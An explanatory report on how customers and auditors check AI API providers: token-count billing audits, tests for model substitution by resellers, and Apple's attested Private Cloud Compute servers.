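Companies that buy from several providers receive bills with different columns and different names for the same thing. The FinOps Foundation, an industry group for people who manage technology spending, supports a common format called the FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification, or FOCUS. Version 1.2, from May 2025, covered "virtual currencies", the credits or tokens some providers use to price their services.

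The steering committee approved FOCUS 1.4 on 4 June 2026. Earlier versions mainly described what a customer had used, so an accounts department could not always match an invoice line to the usage behind it. According to *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* (Alpay and Cowsert, 2026), the new version adds a Billing Period dataset and an Invoice Detail dataset, which shares identifiers with the usage records. It also sets rules for how providers report corrections, so if a host reduced the July bill in September, the customer's software should be able to recognise the change. The dataset on spending commitments grew from 13 columns to 30 and now includes discount rates, which helps large customers check negotiated prices.

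Version 1.5 of FOCUS, which was still in preparation in the summer of 2026, is due to separate AI spending by token type and workload, according to SiliconANGLE's *Walmart turns to FOCUS to simplify multi-cloud and AI cost accountability* (2026). It should also include list prices, according to Techstrong IT's *FinOps Foundation Extends Specification to Rein In Cloud Costs*. Both changes would make the rate check easier to automate.

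An entitlement check needs data on each request. SiliconANGLE's *The next frontier for FOCUS* (2026) reported that this level of detail makes the datasets very large. A company that sends a million requests a day would receive about 30 million rows a month. Many customers will probably settle for daily totals, which don't show whether a call was counted twice.

The FinOps Foundation's *FOCUS Specification* describes a validator, a program that tests whether a provider's data follow the format. The validator can find a missing column or an incorrectly formatted date, but it has no access to the prompts and answers, so a file that lists 900 tokens for a 600-token answer can pass. A common format helps customers calculate with the numbers and compare them with other records, but the numbers still come from the provider.

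### One text, two token counts

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Many model developers publish their tokenizers, so a customer can try to recount the tokens in a prompt or an answer. This works fairly well for prompts, because the host runs the tokenizer on the text it receives. The count may still be a little off if the host adds its own instructions or formatting.

The token count of an answer is harder to recompute because the model produces the answer one token at a time, and different sequences of tokens can spell the same text. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, use the example of the answer "Tangier, Morocco". A model might write it in four tokens: "Tang", "ier", the comma and "Morocco". The host could claim that the model wrote seven, such as "T", "ang", "ier", the comma, "Mor", "oc" and "co".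 The customer would see the same two words but pay 75% more.

The customer could run the published tokenizer on the answer and count four tokens. That is the standard split, but models occasionally split a word differently, so an honest host will sometimes report more tokens than the tokenizer gives. A few extra tokens in one answer therefore don't prove overbilling, and an auditor needs a method that combines weak evidence from many answers.

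### The sequential test

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a test that an auditor can run one answer at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. For each answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text and compares the estimate with the number the host reported.

To make the estimate, the auditor has the model generate the answer again but blocks every token that would depart from the original text. At the start of "Tangier, Morocco", the model can produce "Tang" or "T" but not "Paris". At each step, the auditor rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens to add up to one and samples a token, continuing to the end of the text. The auditor then counts the tokens and repeats the whole process a random number of times, seven on average in the experiments.

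Blocking tokens makes some splits more common than they would be in normal use. The auditor corrects for this by giving each run a weight w, which is the probability of its token sequence in the unrestricted model divided by its probability under the blocking rule. After k runs, the weighted average length is:

R<sub>k</sub> = (w<sub>1</sub> × length<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>k</sub> × length<sub>k</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>k</sub>)

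A weighted average from a few runs still tends to be slightly off in one direction. To remove this bias, the auditor divides the change in the average at each run, R<sub>k</sub> − R<sub>k−1</sub>, by the probability of doing at least k runs, then adds up the results. Any single estimate may be too high or too low, but the estimates are correct on average.

The evidence from one answer, E, is the reported token count minus the estimated count. If the estimate for "Tangier, Morocco" is 4.1, a report of four tokens gives E = −0.1 and a report of seven gives E = 2.9.

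The auditor combines the evidence in a running product M, which starts at 1. After each answer:

new M = old M × (1 + λ × E)

The number λ (lambda) controls how strongly each answer counts. The auditor also chooses α (alpha), the highest acceptable chance of ever accusing an honest host, and accuses the host when M exceeds 1/α, which is 20 when α is 0.05.

In a simplified case, a host adds exactly three tokens to every answer, the estimates are perfect and λ is 0.015. Each answer then multiplies M by 1 + 0.015 × 3 = 1.045.

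| Answers checked | M |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 9.0 |
| 68 | 19.9 |
| 69 | 20.8 |

The alarm comes at the 69th answer, or at the 202nd if the host adds only one token each time. Real evidence varies from answer to answer, so M would not rise this smoothly.

An honest host is unlikely to set off the alarm because its E averages zero. The process resembles a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, so the expected amount stays at $1. If the gambler had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, stopping there would yield more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average, which is impossible with fair bets. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the auditor continues. This guarantee holds even if the auditor keeps looking at the results and stops at a convenient moment, which would invalidate many ordinary statistical tests.

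The argument requires that the gambler can't go into debt, so 1 + λE must never fall below zero, which limits λ. At λ = 0.07, for example, the host's count could be about 14 tokens below the estimate before 1 + λE turned negative. With a larger λ, the test detects cheating sooner but leaves less room for answers that happen to be shorter than estimated.

The researchers tried the test on simulated hosts that served three small open models from the Llama, Ministral and Gemma families. For each model, they found the largest λ that kept the product positive on 400 honest answers, then used 90% of that value. This gave 0.07, 0.13 and 0.19, all well above the value in the simplified case. They audited each honest host 150 times, with up to 100 answers per audit, and never raised a false alarm.

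The dishonest hosts split one, two or three tokens per answer into smaller pieces. Some chose the tokens at random, while others were more careful and reported a false split only if the model could plausibly have produced it, otherwise giving the true count. The auditors caught both kinds after fewer than about 70 answers. The careful hosts were less predictable and sometimes took longer to catch, partly because they cheated less often.

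The overcharges in these experiments are small. At $10 per million tokens, three extra tokens per answer bring in $30 per million answers. A host would hardly risk its reputation for that, so a dishonest one would probably inflate its counts by more, which the test would detect faster. A software fault could also cause a small excess, and the same test would reveal it.

### Access to the model

The auditor needs the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token. For an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, an auditor with suitable hardware can calculate them without the host's help. For a proprietary model, the developer must give the auditor access, or a regulator must require it. In further experiments, approximate probabilities worked about as well as exact ones.

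Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that an auditor will always need some access, because detecting a false count requires knowing how the model normally behaves. They point to Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act, which lets market surveillance authorities obtain a system's source code when other ways of checking it have failed. That article applies to high-risk AI systems and gives access to public authorities, so a customer with a doubtful bill for contract summaries could not use it.

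An auditor can test prompts, answers and reported token counts that customers saved months earlier, without sending new requests. A host would therefore gain little by behaving well only when it suspects an audit. The auditor needs to know which model and settings produced the answers, because if the host secretly used a different model, the estimates would be for the wrong one.

The method also requires the text that the host charged for, so it can check the token count only of the visible answer, which for many reasoning models is the smaller part of the bill.

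### Hidden reasoning

*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes the usage record for a request to OpenAI's o4-mini model. The prompt had 130 tokens and the output had 2,950, of which 2,624 were reasoning and 326 were in the answer the customer saw. The customer paid the output price for all 2,950.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) measured about 25 reasoning tokens per answer token with o4-mini and o3, 39 with o1 and 46 with o3-mini. At these ratios, more than 95% of the output tokens a customer pays for are hidden.

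Hosts have motives besides billing for hiding a model's reasoning. The text is long and full of false starts, competitors could use it to train a copy of the model, and it can help people get around the model's safety rules. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that commercial hosts will not publish the reasoning, and look for audits that keep it secret. Anthropic took a step in this direction with Claude Opus 4, which returned the full reasoning to customers in encrypted form.

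The same research group designed two such audits, which use different evidence. The first, *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses fingerprints of the hidden tokens. The host divides the hidden reasoning into blocks and uses an embedding program chosen by the auditor to convert each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning. The host then hashes these lists, arranges the hashes in a tree like the one described for append-only logs, and gives the auditor the root.

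When a customer questions a bill, the auditor asks for a random sample of the fingerprints and checks that each belongs to the tree. The host can't easily claim 5,000 tokens if its tree has places for only 3,000. Because the host could fill extra places with junk, the auditor also uses two small neural networks to score how well the sampled tokens fit their block and how well the block fits the visible answer. Random words or reasoning copied from another request should score badly.

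In experiments with reasoning from the open model DeepSeek-R1, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. It did worse when the inflation was modest, catching the host about 40% of the time when forged tokens made up 10% of the total. A host that failed the audit could then try to justify its charges by disclosing the reasoning.

PALACE, the second proposal, uses a language model to estimate how much reasoning a task should have taken, based on the prompt and the visible answer. It needs no fingerprints. A hard geometry problem, for example, should need more reasoning than a request for a capital city. The model must be trained on examples that include the full reasoning, and the host supplies them. A separate program sorts each prompt by subject and selects a version of the model trained for that subject.

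Wang and colleagues count an estimate as correct if it is within 33% of the true number. For the request with 2,624 reasoning tokens, any estimate from about 1,760 to 3,490 would be correct. With the smaller of two Qwen models, PALACE met this standard for 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems, 58% of coding tasks and 60% of medical questions. Simple networks that saw only the lengths of the prompt and answer usually did much worse.

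These results are too imprecise to settle a dispute over one request. Over many requests, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. With the same model, the estimated totals were off by 5% to 17%, depending on the subject. PALACE might therefore detect a host that doubled its reasoning token counts for a month, but would probably miss one that added 10%.

### Evidence supplied by the audited company

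CoIn and PALACE both depend partly on the host's honesty. In CoIn, the host calculates the fingerprints from text that the auditor never sees. The tree shows that the host has not changed the fingerprints since sending the root, but not that the model produced the tokens behind them. In PALACE, the host supplies the training examples. If their reasoning is already padded, the auditor's model will learn that padded reasoning is normal. Wang and colleagues require that the examples verifiably come from the host's own models. This would rule out invented text, but not text from a model that the host had instructed to reason at unnecessary length.

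The researchers acknowledged part of this problem in the PALACE paper, writing that cryptographic methods such as CoIn offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process and can choose what to reveal. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that a provider could pass three recently proposed token audits while heavily inflating its counts.

A proof can be valid even if the audited company invented the number it starts from, so an auditor should find out where each piece of evidence comes from before relying on the mathematics applied to it. For token counts, an attestation or a second run of the same requests on someone else's machines would be harder to fake than a count reported by the company.

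An independent tester can already check bills for open-weight models by running the customer's prompts again. It could send a few hundred of them to its own copy of the model, where all the reasoning is visible, and compare the average output length with the average number of tokens the host billed. It would need that many prompts because lengths vary from run to run, and it would have to use the same settings as the host. An independent tester can't do this for a proprietary model, because only the developer and its chosen partners can run it.

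The papers on the sequential test, CoIn, PALACE and Token Inflation use simulated cheating to show what a dishonest host could do and what an auditor might detect. Their results are not evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or any other named company inflates its bills. The overcharges that Lin and colleagues measured are better evidence of actual billing errors, but they involve only two anonymous resellers and concern the rate charged per token rather than the number of tokens billed.

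### Accurate counts of padded answers

A bill can pass all three checks and still be higher than it should be. A host that earns money per token could make the model write longer answers, for example by adding a hidden instruction to explain everything in detail. A recount would confirm the total, because the customer would have received every token on the bill.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested 15 anonymous third-party services for signs of this and flagged seven. They could not see how the services were set up, and they say the results do not prove deliberate padding. A service might add an instruction because it believes customers prefer thorough answers. Chen and colleagues would still count an undisclosed instruction as inflation, because they think customers should decide whether to pay for the extra text.

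Customers can limit how much they lose to padding by setting a maximum length for each answer and a monthly spending cap, though neither helps them detect it. They can also negotiate a fixed price per request or per finished task, so that the bill doesn't depend on the token count. The host then earns more by doing less work, so the customer has to watch for answers that are too short or come from a cheaper model.

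## Tests of whether the advertised model is the one being served

A host or reseller can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one the customer ordered. Researchers call this model substitution. The customer may not notice, because the cheaper model handles many ordinary requests well enough. Researchers test for substitution by comparing a service's answers with those from a source they trust. These tests can often show that two services behave differently but are much worse at showing why.

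### Seventeen unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited what it calls shadow APIs. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) These services sell access to proprietary models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers don't offer it. The services use their own accounts with the developers and don't publish where they send customers' requests. OpenRouter discloses its routing, so it doesn't count as a shadow API.

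The researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code that two AI conferences had accepted in 2024. They found 92 projects that called a language model over the internet, 21 of which used an unofficial reseller. They then searched GitHub for the resellers' addresses, added any new addresses from the projects they found, and repeated the search until nothing new appeared. This produced 17 resellers and 187 papers, of which 116 had passed peer review. Fifteen of the resellers belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. Four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

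Zhang and colleagues tested three services more closely, which they call A, E and H. All three were popular and open to the public, and all sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The researchers tested eight models at each service, or 24 combinations, between September and December 2025. They don't extend the results to the other 14 services.

The largest differences involved Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, it scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. On a test of legal reasoning, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers. Other results were much closer. In mathematics and science, service E averaged less than three points below the official services. Higher reseller prices did not come with more accurate answers.

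A scientist who used one of these services may have published results about a model that never produced them. But low scores alone don't show that a service substituted another model, since the right model can also perform badly with the wrong settings.

### How a fingerprint test works

To identify the models, Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends questions different models tend to answer in recognisably different ways. The program converts the answers into a list of numbers and measures its distance from stored lists for known models. The model with the closest list is the match. The distance is never zero, even for a genuine model, because its answers vary from one run to the next.

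The researchers also compared each distance with the one they measured for the developer's own service. They treated a correct match as doubtful if its distance was more than 1.25 times the official one. Five of the 24 results show how this worked:

| Model sold | Service | Closest match | Distance | Official distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | H | GPT-5 | 16.24 | 13.14 | Pass |
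| GPT-5-mini | A | GPT-5-mini | 18.63 | 14.57 | Doubtful |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 17.43 | 20.01 | Fail |
| GPT-5 | A | GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model | 20.88 | 13.14 | Fail |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | 18.04 | 14.57 | Fail |

Altogether, 11 of the 24 combinations (45.83%) matched the wrong model, and three more were doubtful.

The researchers checked the method on six services of their own, three honest and three that secretly used another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest service in 3% of tests and missed 5% of the substitutions. With a 3% false-flag rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one failure on average, so chance is a poor explanation for 11 failures. The check was easier than the real audit, though, because LLMmap's database already contained every model behind the six services.

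The individual matches are less convincing than the total. In four of the 11 failures, the match was a newer or larger model than the one the customer had ordered, as in the last row of the table. Such a substitution would not obviously save money, and LLMmap may have confused closely related models. The GPT-5 sold by services A and E matched GLM-4-9B, yet it scored only two to eight points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model as small as GLM-4-9B would probably do far worse. LLMmap always returns the nearest model in its database, so these services may have used a model that isn't in the database, or GPT-5 with unusual settings.

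LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, although the match at service A was doubtful, but the model still failed most of the medical questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers supplied the real model but reduced or switched off its reasoning to save money. The three services' scores were almost identical, so they may also have shared a supplier or a software setting.

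The researchers caution that a difference in behaviour does not reveal its cause, and that a fingerprint match makes a model's identity probable but does not prove it or show what the seller intended. A pass applies only to the period of the test, because a reseller can change its supplier the next day.

They therefore recommend repeating a short test every day or every few thousand requests, and avoiding any service that fails. But with a false-flag rate of 3%, an honest service that faced an independent test every day would have about a 60% chance of failing at least once in 30 days. Running a second, larger test after a first failure would be fairer.

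### What black-box tests can and cannot detect

A fingerprint test is a black-box test, meaning it uses only what a customer can see. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several such tests on subtler kinds of substitution, including quantization, which compresses a model by storing its weights as less precise numbers. A compressed model needs less memory and often runs faster, so it costs less to serve.

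| Test | What it can detect | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model what it is | The model's family and developer | A hidden instruction can give the model another name, and models rarely know their own size or compression |
| A program trained on models' writing styles | A different model (about 98% accuracy in earlier work) or a different size of the same one (about 80%) | Compressed versions, where it was right about half the time, the same as guessing |
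| Benchmark scores | A much weaker model | Compression: one large Llama model scored 78.17% on a general test, and its compressed version 77.84% |
| A statistical comparison of two batches of answers | Some complete substitutions | A mixture with 20% of answers from a compressed model, which it flagged no more often than chance |
| Log probabilities, the model's own figures for how likely each token was | Compression and small version changes | Hosts that don't supply the figures, and differences in hardware or software |

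Model Equality Testing, the statistical comparison, measures how much a batch of answers from the suspect service differs from a batch from a trusted copy of the model. A computer then mixes all the answers and splits them at random into two new batches, perhaps a thousand times. If the random batches rarely differ as much as the original ones, the two sources probably don't behave alike. When Zhang and colleagues used this method on their own six services, it missed 19% of the substitutions, compared with 5% for LLMmap.

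An even simpler test is to turn off the randomness in a model's answers and check whether they exactly match those from a known copy of the model. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts and two small open-weight models. The answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, and one changed token can change everything after it, so a tester who required identical text would accuse honest hosts.

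A dishonest host can also recognise well-known benchmark questions, send those to the advertised model and use a cheaper one for everything else. Testers therefore need new prompts that resemble ordinary work and an account that the host can't connect to them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available to users was reliable against a host determined to cheat, and they saw more promise in signed evidence from the hardware.

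### Services that swap only some answers

A host might substitute a cheaper model for only one request in ten. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents an audit for such cases, called IRIS, which repeatedly asks the service for random digits or short random strings. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, such as choosing certain digits too often. A program scores how unusual each answer would be for the advertised model. An answer that scores above a chosen threshold is called a tell.

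A short calculation gives the number of requests an auditor needs in the best case. Suppose the host swaps 10% of answers, and 42% of swapped answers are tells. The chance that any one request produces a tell from the cheap model is then:

0.10 × 0.42 = 0.042

The chance that n requests all fail to produce one is (1 − 0.042)<sup>n</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−0.042n</sup>. The auditor wants this to be no more than δ (delta), the acceptable chance of missing the swap. Solving for n gives:

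n = ln(1/δ) / (share swapped × chance that a swapped answer is a tell)

If δ is 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, and dividing that by 0.042 gives a little over 71, so the auditor needs 72 requests. Reducing the chance of a miss from 5% to 1% raises the number to 110. If the host swaps 1% of answers instead of 10%, the auditor needs 714 requests to keep the chance of a miss at 5%.

The formula assumes that an auditor can accuse the host after a single tell, which is safe only if the genuine model almost never produces one. If 1% of the genuine model's answers contained a tell, an auditor sending 72 requests would wrongly accuse about half of all honest hosts. To keep that share to 5%, the genuine model would have to produce a tell in no more than about one in 1,400 answers. Proving that tells are so rare would take some 4,300 answers from a trusted copy, even if none contained a tell, compared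 with the 72 needed to test the host.

If honest answers are tells more often, the auditor has to count all the tells and look for an excess. Suppose 5% of honest answers and 42% of swapped ones are tells. If the host swaps 10% of answers, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 8.7%. Detecting that difference takes roughly 490 requests if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the swaps. If the host swaps 5% of answers, detection takes about 1,750 requests.

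Sending more requests doesn't help if the cheap model and the real one produce tells at nearly the same rate. If both produced them in 5% of their answers, the overall rate would be 5% however many answers the host swapped, so even a million requests wouldn't reveal the swap. If the rates differed slightly, enough requests would detect the difference, but honest hosts also differ slightly from one another, so the test would flag them too.

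Zhang, Zhang and Qin tested IRIS on mixtures of real answers from 17 models. They paired each model with every possible substitute, which gave 272 pairs, and set aside 54 in which the signal was too weak. For the rest, they sent 80 requests per audit and used a cautious test that compares the number of tells with the honest rate:

| Share of answers swapped | Audits that flagged the service |
|---|---|
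| 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

IRIS can therefore catch a host that swaps a third of its answers, but it usually misses one that swaps a tenth. Many of the 54 excluded pairs were closely related models, such as different sizes of the same model. A dishonest host also has more reason to substitute a closely related model, because customers are less likely to notice. The average false-flag rate was low, but it reached 56% for one pair whose calibration sample of honest answers happened to contain no tells.

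### Honest causes of difference

The same researchers used IRIS to compare companies that served one open-weight model, and it distinguished the companies in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to differences in compression and in the low-level software that runs on the chips. Compression is legitimate if the host discloses it, and many customers would accept slightly different answers at a lower price, but a customer who pays for full precision and receives a compressed model has a fair complaint.

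A host's settings can also change a model's answers. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and a host may add its own instructions to every prompt. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that either can shift the answers enough to cause a false accusation of substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that allows for legitimate settings, which tend to shift a whole batch of answers together, whereas substituting another model for some requests changes only some of the answers.

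A host can also serve the right model badly by mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three faults lowered the quality of its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic made it worse, and it affected 16% at its peak on 31 August. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips, and could make the software discard the most likely next token.

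An outside tester would have struggled to find the first fault in early August. Even if 42% of the affected answers had revealed it, the tester would have needed almost 900 requests under the best-case formula. That formula assumes that each request is independent, but Anthropic's routing tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so a tester could have sent hundreds of them to one healthy machine.

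Anthropic itself took weeks to find the cause. Users began complaining in early August, but the company did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the relevant conversations. Anthropic said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, but customers had no independent way to check that.

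Complaints returned in 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fortune (2026) reported that the head of Claude Code responded by pointing to two changes in how much the model reasoned, one of which lowered the default to medium effort. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later also cited a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning and an instruction to write shorter answers. The company said its API was unaffected, so a fingerprint test through the API would have missed the problem, which was in the software around the model.

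A failed test is weak evidence of a broken promise unless the host has said exactly what it will serve. A useful contract would specify the model version, the numerical precision, the longest text the service accepts, and any instructions or reasoning limits the host adds, and would require notice of changes. The customer could then complain about a difference without proving that the host meant to cheat.

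### Tests that developers publish for other hosts

The developer of an open-weight model has a reason to check how other companies run it, because users tend to blame the model for a host's mistakes. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, first published a test of whether hosts correctly handled tool calls, which are a model's requests to use another program, such as a search engine. It released a broader set of tests with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says that users kept reporting odd benchmark scores, and that many of these came from incorrect settings. Moonshot AI also found widespread differences between its own service and others.

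The set has six parts:

- a check that the host enforces the required settings
- a five-minute test of reading text in images
- a broader test of how the host processes images
- a mathematics test with very long answers, which can reveal memory faults and damage from compression
- a test of whether the model makes tool calls at the right times and in the right format
- a full programming test, which Moonshot AI has not released.

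The first and simplest test, described in EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, sends short requests with forbidden values, such as the wrong temperature. A correctly configured host rejects these requests, but one that accepts them may give customers worse answers without warning.

For some of the other parts, Moonshot AI publishes the scores of its own service, such as 98.4% on the mathematics test. A host that scores 85% would know something is wrong, and the pattern of failures may help it find the cause. The tests are therefore more useful for repair than a fingerprint, which gives only a model name and a distance. Moonshot AI also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before customers arrive.

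Moonshot AI competes with the hosts it tests. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* cites an outside evaluation to promote the company's own service as much better at tool calls. Moonshot's planned public ranking of hosts could therefore also serve as advertising. Other people can repeat most of the tests, which limits bias. But hosts can easily recognise the published questions, so the tests are better at catching careless hosts than dishonest ones.

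### Access, data and computing power

A tester's costs depend on the method. The table compares what four of them require:

| Method | Source of comparison | Size of the test | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Stored answers from many known models | At least 24 questions, as Zhang and colleagues recommend | A server with AI chips to build the database |
| IRIS | Answers from a trusted service and likely substitutes | 80 requests in the main trial, plus the calibration answers | Little, since the classifier is small |
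| API-TAIL | The tester's own copy of the model | 200 requests, costing under $0.16 | Two to eight minutes on an AI chip |
| Moonshot AI's tests | The developer's published scores | Several full benchmarks | About 15 hours on 16 AI chips |

Getting reference answers is usually a bigger obstacle than money. A tester can't run its own copy of a proprietary model, so it has to compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service or an authorised partner. In a country where the developer doesn't sell access, the tester also needs someone abroad to collect the reference answers.

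Such comparisons cannot show whether the developer itself is serving the model it advertised. An outsider can at best save answers from release day and repeat the same requests later. *AgentProv* (2026) suggests recording which tools a model chooses, because ordinary text is becoming a less reliable fingerprint for AI agents. A change in those choices would still not show whether the developer had replaced the model, compressed it or changed its instructions.

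Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how well extra data or computing power can make up for limited access. In one experiment, they trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated developers who sometimes reported a model's response to a different input, which the auditor had to detect. Access to the model's internal calculations mattered most, and the early layers helped more than the late ones. When the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people, data and computing power mattered more than access.

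Small classifiers are much simpler than language models, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over. But substitution resembles the first task, since the host passes off one model's answer as another's. If the resemblance holds, sending more requests would only partly make up for the lack of inside access. An auditor inside the company could hash the weights file and compare the hash with the developer's, though a match would not prove that the server was running that file when it answered a customer.

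## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and proof of what software is running

An attestation is a chip's signed statement about the software it is running. It lets a customer check a remote server without taking the operator's word for it. Apple built Private Cloud Compute, an AI service announced in 2024, on this idea. The service handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, such as summarising an email. Apple designed it so that its own staff can't read the requests and outsiders can inspect the software.

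Encryption alone can't achieve this, because a model has to read the text to summarise it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the further steps the company takes.

### From start-up to reply

When a user asks an iPhone to summarise an email from a doctor, the protection begins before the request, when the server starts up. The server measures its software by calculating a hash of each component. It runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and nobody can add to the approved code while the server is running. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chip, enforces these restrictions and guards the server's secret keys.

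Before the phone sends the email, it requests an attestation, which contains the measurements and the server's public key and is signed by the chip. Apple certifies a server's keys only after vetting the hardware. It takes high-resolution images of the components at the factory and checks the machine again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process.

The phone then checks for the measurements in a public log of approved releases. The log is append-only, so Apple can't quietly remove a release. If the approved release has the (invented) hash 7c1e and an engineer adds a line that saves every prompt, the hash might become e904. The phone won't encrypt the email for a server that reports e904 unless that release is in the log too. To get around this, the engineer would need Apple to sign the altered software and list it permanently in the public log.

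If the check succeeds, the phone encrypts the email so that only servers that passed can open it. The machines that distribute requests among the servers don't have the keys. One server decrypts the email, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data. At every restart, the Secure Enclave creates a new random key for the server's disk and doesn't keep the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

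Apple left remote login and debugging tools out of its Private Cloud Compute servers, so administrators cannot get into them, even during a breakdown. The servers also have no general-purpose logging, and only measurements and log entries that Apple has specified in advance can leave them. This is good for privacy but leaves an auditor very little evidence about a disputed answer.

An insider could still tamper with one server and try to steer a particular person's requests to it. Apple makes this harder by sending requests through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address, and by using credentials that don't identify the user. The phone also encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, so a single compromised server could decrypt only a small share of requests.

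### What researchers can inspect

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release within 90 days of the release entering the log, so phones may send data to software that no outsider has examined yet. The log entry still commits Apple to that exact software, so a researcher could later find a hidden function that copies the data.

In October 2024 Apple released a research environment that runs the server software, with minor changes, in a virtual machine on a Mac. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that researchers can use it to check the log, modify the software and run demonstration models. Apple also published the source code of some security components and offered rewards for finding flaws. It pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs an attacker's own code with unrestricted permissions, and up to $250,000 for one that exposes a user's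 request data outside the protected system.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid $150,000 for a flaw that one of the security company's researchers found with the research environment. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the public record of the flaw, an attacker in a privileged position on the network might have been able to leak sensitive information. Apple has fixed the flaw, and the record lists no known exploitation. Servers running the flawed release could have passed the phone's check, because Apple had approved that release.

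In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's client software on a Mac and an iPhone and confirmed that it follows the published protocol. They also altered the credentials that prove a device may use the service. The live service accepted some single-use credentials between two and five times. It also accepted a longer-lasting credential with a blank signature, although Apple's published source code includes a check for this.

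These faults didn't expose anyone's requests, and an intruder would still have needed a valid single-use credential. The missing check is more worrying for auditors, because researchers who read only the source code would have believed that the service applied it. Apple's builds aren't reproducible, meaning that outsiders can't compile the source code and get the same files that Apple runs. They have to study the compiled software, which is much slower. Dittmar and colleagues reported their findings to Apple before publication, and the company clarified its documentation but left the protocol and checks unchanged.

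The same researchers sent the service more than 40,000 requests and found that its answers didn't depend on earlier ones. That fits Apple's promise to store nothing, but it's weak evidence, because a server can save a prompt without using it in later answers.

The phone can't check how a server gets its certificate, but the accounting firm EY has examined that process. Its *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concludes that Apple's controls over the process were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. Every server must pass five checks before Apple certifies it. EY gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of the AI service, and it excluded the physical security that three data-centre companies provide. Even with Private Cloud Compute, then, users rely partly on a report that Apple commissions and pays for.

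### The move to Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, where it runs on Intel processors and Nvidia chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps complete control of the software and that its devices trust only software it has approved. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the Google hardware in use. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation relies on security hardware from at least two independent companies.

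Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview, so early users may not have had all of them. EY's audit period ended before the extension began.

The service is also taking on longer tasks. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a new table of contents entry in Apple's security guide, for an agent with "bounded cross-request state". This suggests that the server now keeps some information between requests in a conversation. In 2024 Apple promised to keep nothing after returning a response, so an auditor should ask what the limit is and when the server deletes the information.

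### Who checks the attestation elsewhere

Other companies offer confidential AI processing, but an attestation protects a customer only if somebody checks it. On an iPhone this happens automatically.

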